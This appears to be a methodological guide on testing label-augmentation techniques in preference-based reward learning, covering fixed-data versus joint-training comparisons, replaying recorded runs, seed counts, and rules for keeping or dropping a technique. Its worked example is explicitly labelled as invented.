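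**All three settings should use the same number of labels.** The experimenter chooses a task where the reward matters, then runs joint training without the technique and saves every clip, label and transition. The saved comparisons become the fixed dataset. The fully offline test trains policies on the saved transitions, while the frozen-reward test trains new policies in the environment. Both tests compare a reward model trained with the technique to one trained without it. The experimenter then runs joint training with the technique, using as many labels as the first run.

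The test should match the methods on human effort as well as the number of answers. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a judge has to assess two clips to make a comparison but only one to give a rating. If people have to label extra pairs to check a technique's accuracy, the baseline should get the same number of extra labels for training.

New policies should also be trained for the same number of steps as were used while correcting the reward, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* recommends. Even then, a reward learned jointly may train new policies poorly, as McKinney and colleagues found. It is more useful to compare results with and without the technique in the same setting than to compare results between settings.

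Researchers can save the joint run that used the technique as well as the baseline run, then replay each recording in its original order to train two reward models, one with the technique and one without. They can then test all four models on the same new pairs, half from each recording. If the technique lowers the accuracy of models trained on the baseline's recording, it has made learning worse even though the policy's behaviour is the same. If a model trained without the technique does worse on the technique's recording than on the baseline's, the technique has changed the data for the worse.

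One test is to **switch the technique off midway** by copying the joint run at the halfway point and continuing it both with and without the technique. The run without it must also drop the augmented pairs already in the dataset, or they will keep affecting the reward. If the policy recovers quickly, that suggests the technique was still doing harm. If it doesn't recover, the damage may already be in its behaviour or in the comparisons collected so far.

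*LEASE* measured the accuracy of its pseudo-labels on fixed data. In joint training, the accuracy of added labels should be measured on the latest policy's clips in every round. A scripted teacher can check inferred pairs in the same way, and can check cropped pairs by adding up the true reward in each crop. The check should also include clips of behaviour the policy has abandoned, since errors there can persist unnoticed. With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

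Reward spread and true return are both useful to track during joint training. Reward spread is the standard deviation of the reward model's predicted totals across the current policy's clips. It helps to measure this before and after any normalisation, because low reward variance can slow learning even when the rankings are correct. If true return is poor but the reward model scores a known good policy above the trained one, policy training may be at fault.

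**Run enough seeds.** A seed sets the random choices in one training run. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, each version needs roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. SURF beat PEBBLE by 121 points on Walker walk in Kharyal and colleagues' experiments, with standard deviations of just over 200. If those figures describe variation between runs, confirming a gap of that size would take about 50 runs per method. On the cheetah task, where the gap was 33 points, it would take about 350.

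Testing the same policy many times doesn't replace training more policies. Muslimani and colleagues evaluated each reward function over 125 episodes, but from only five training runs. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 new policies in each condition, five for each of ten learned rewards. A comparison of reward-learning methods should average the five policies for each reward, which leaves ten independent results.

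### An invented example

Suppose a team adds pseudo-labels to a joint-training method for a robot-arm task. The numbers in this example are invented. The team has 400 human labels and trains each version 20 times. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The standard deviation between runs is 15.

| Test | Without pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels |
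|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, fixed comparisons | 84% | 89% |
| Return, fully offline | 52 | 55 |
| Return, frozen reward | 58 | 60 |
| Return, joint training | 74 | 62 |
| Return, pseudo-labels off from halfway | – | 64 |
| Accuracy after replaying the baseline's recording | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy after replaying the pseudo-label recording | 69% | 61% |

Pseudo-labels raised held-out accuracy by five points but lowered the joint-training return by 12. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is about 2 to 22 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only five runs per version, the interval would range from a 34-point drop to a 10-point gain. The small gains in the other two settings could easily be due to chance.

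The replays suggest a self-reinforcing feedback loop through the policy's behaviour. On the baseline's recording, pseudo-labels did not reduce accuracy. On the other recording, even the reward model without pseudo-labels was less accurate, so the data had become less useful. Adding pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by another eight points. Switching them off halfway barely helped, perhaps because the policy had already stopped producing the behaviour that would correct the reward.

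To test this explanation, the team repeats joint training with pseudo-labels but uses 20 of the 400 human labels to compare abandoned behaviour with current behaviour. The return rises from 62 to 72. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the lower end of the confidence interval for the improvement is barely above zero.

Other causes would produce different results:

| Likely cause | Result of the replays | Change that should help |
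|---|---|---|
| Shifted trajectories | The technique does worse on newer clips, even in the baseline's recording | Dropping older augmented pairs |
| Feedback through behaviour | Harm appears mainly with the technique's own recording | Asking the judge about abandoned behaviour |
| Feedback through labels | Confident mistakes persist, even in the baseline's recording | Correcting the pseudo-labels |
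| Reward scale | Rankings stay accurate but rewards are less spread out | Rescaling the reward |
| Chance | Results change direction between sets of runs | Running more seeds |

Correcting pseudo-labels would help even if their errors came from ordinary noise rather than feedback. To tell the two apart, the team could replace the model's mistakes with the same number of random ones. If the model's own mistakes do more harm, as they did in Tan and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, feedback is the more likely explanation.

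Several causes can operate together, and the replays can miss some of them. For example, a drop in performance that appears only in joint training may come from a critic that adapts too slowly to the changing reward. Freezing the reward for longer between updates, while keeping the total number of labels the same, can help check this.

### When to keep, weaken or drop a technique

Before the experiment, decide how large a loss in true return would matter. The invented team might choose five points. It can then apply these rules:

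- **Keep the technique** if the confidence interval for joint training rules out a loss of more than five points and the average return improves by enough to justify the extra work. An improvement in held-out accuracy isn't necessary.
- **Weaken it** if it helps early in training but hurts later, or if a particular setting causes the harm. Depending on the technique, this could mean cutting less from each clip, giving pseudo-labels less weight, using inferred pairs only from recent rounds, or smoothing labels less. Test the new setting on new seeds, since the best of several settings may have won by luck.
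- **Fix the cause instead** if a targeted change removes the loss. In the example, the team should confirm with more runs that 20 labels on abandoned behaviour are enough. It should also give the baseline the same kind of queries, in case they help without pseudo-labels too.
- **Drop it** if a meaningful loss remains after these changes, or if spending the same money on more human labels gives a better policy.
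- **Leave it out for now** if the interval includes both a useful gain and a meaningful loss and the team can't afford more runs.

Changing the task, the judge, the reward normalisation or how the method selects clips can affect whether the technique helps, so the test needs repeating after each change.
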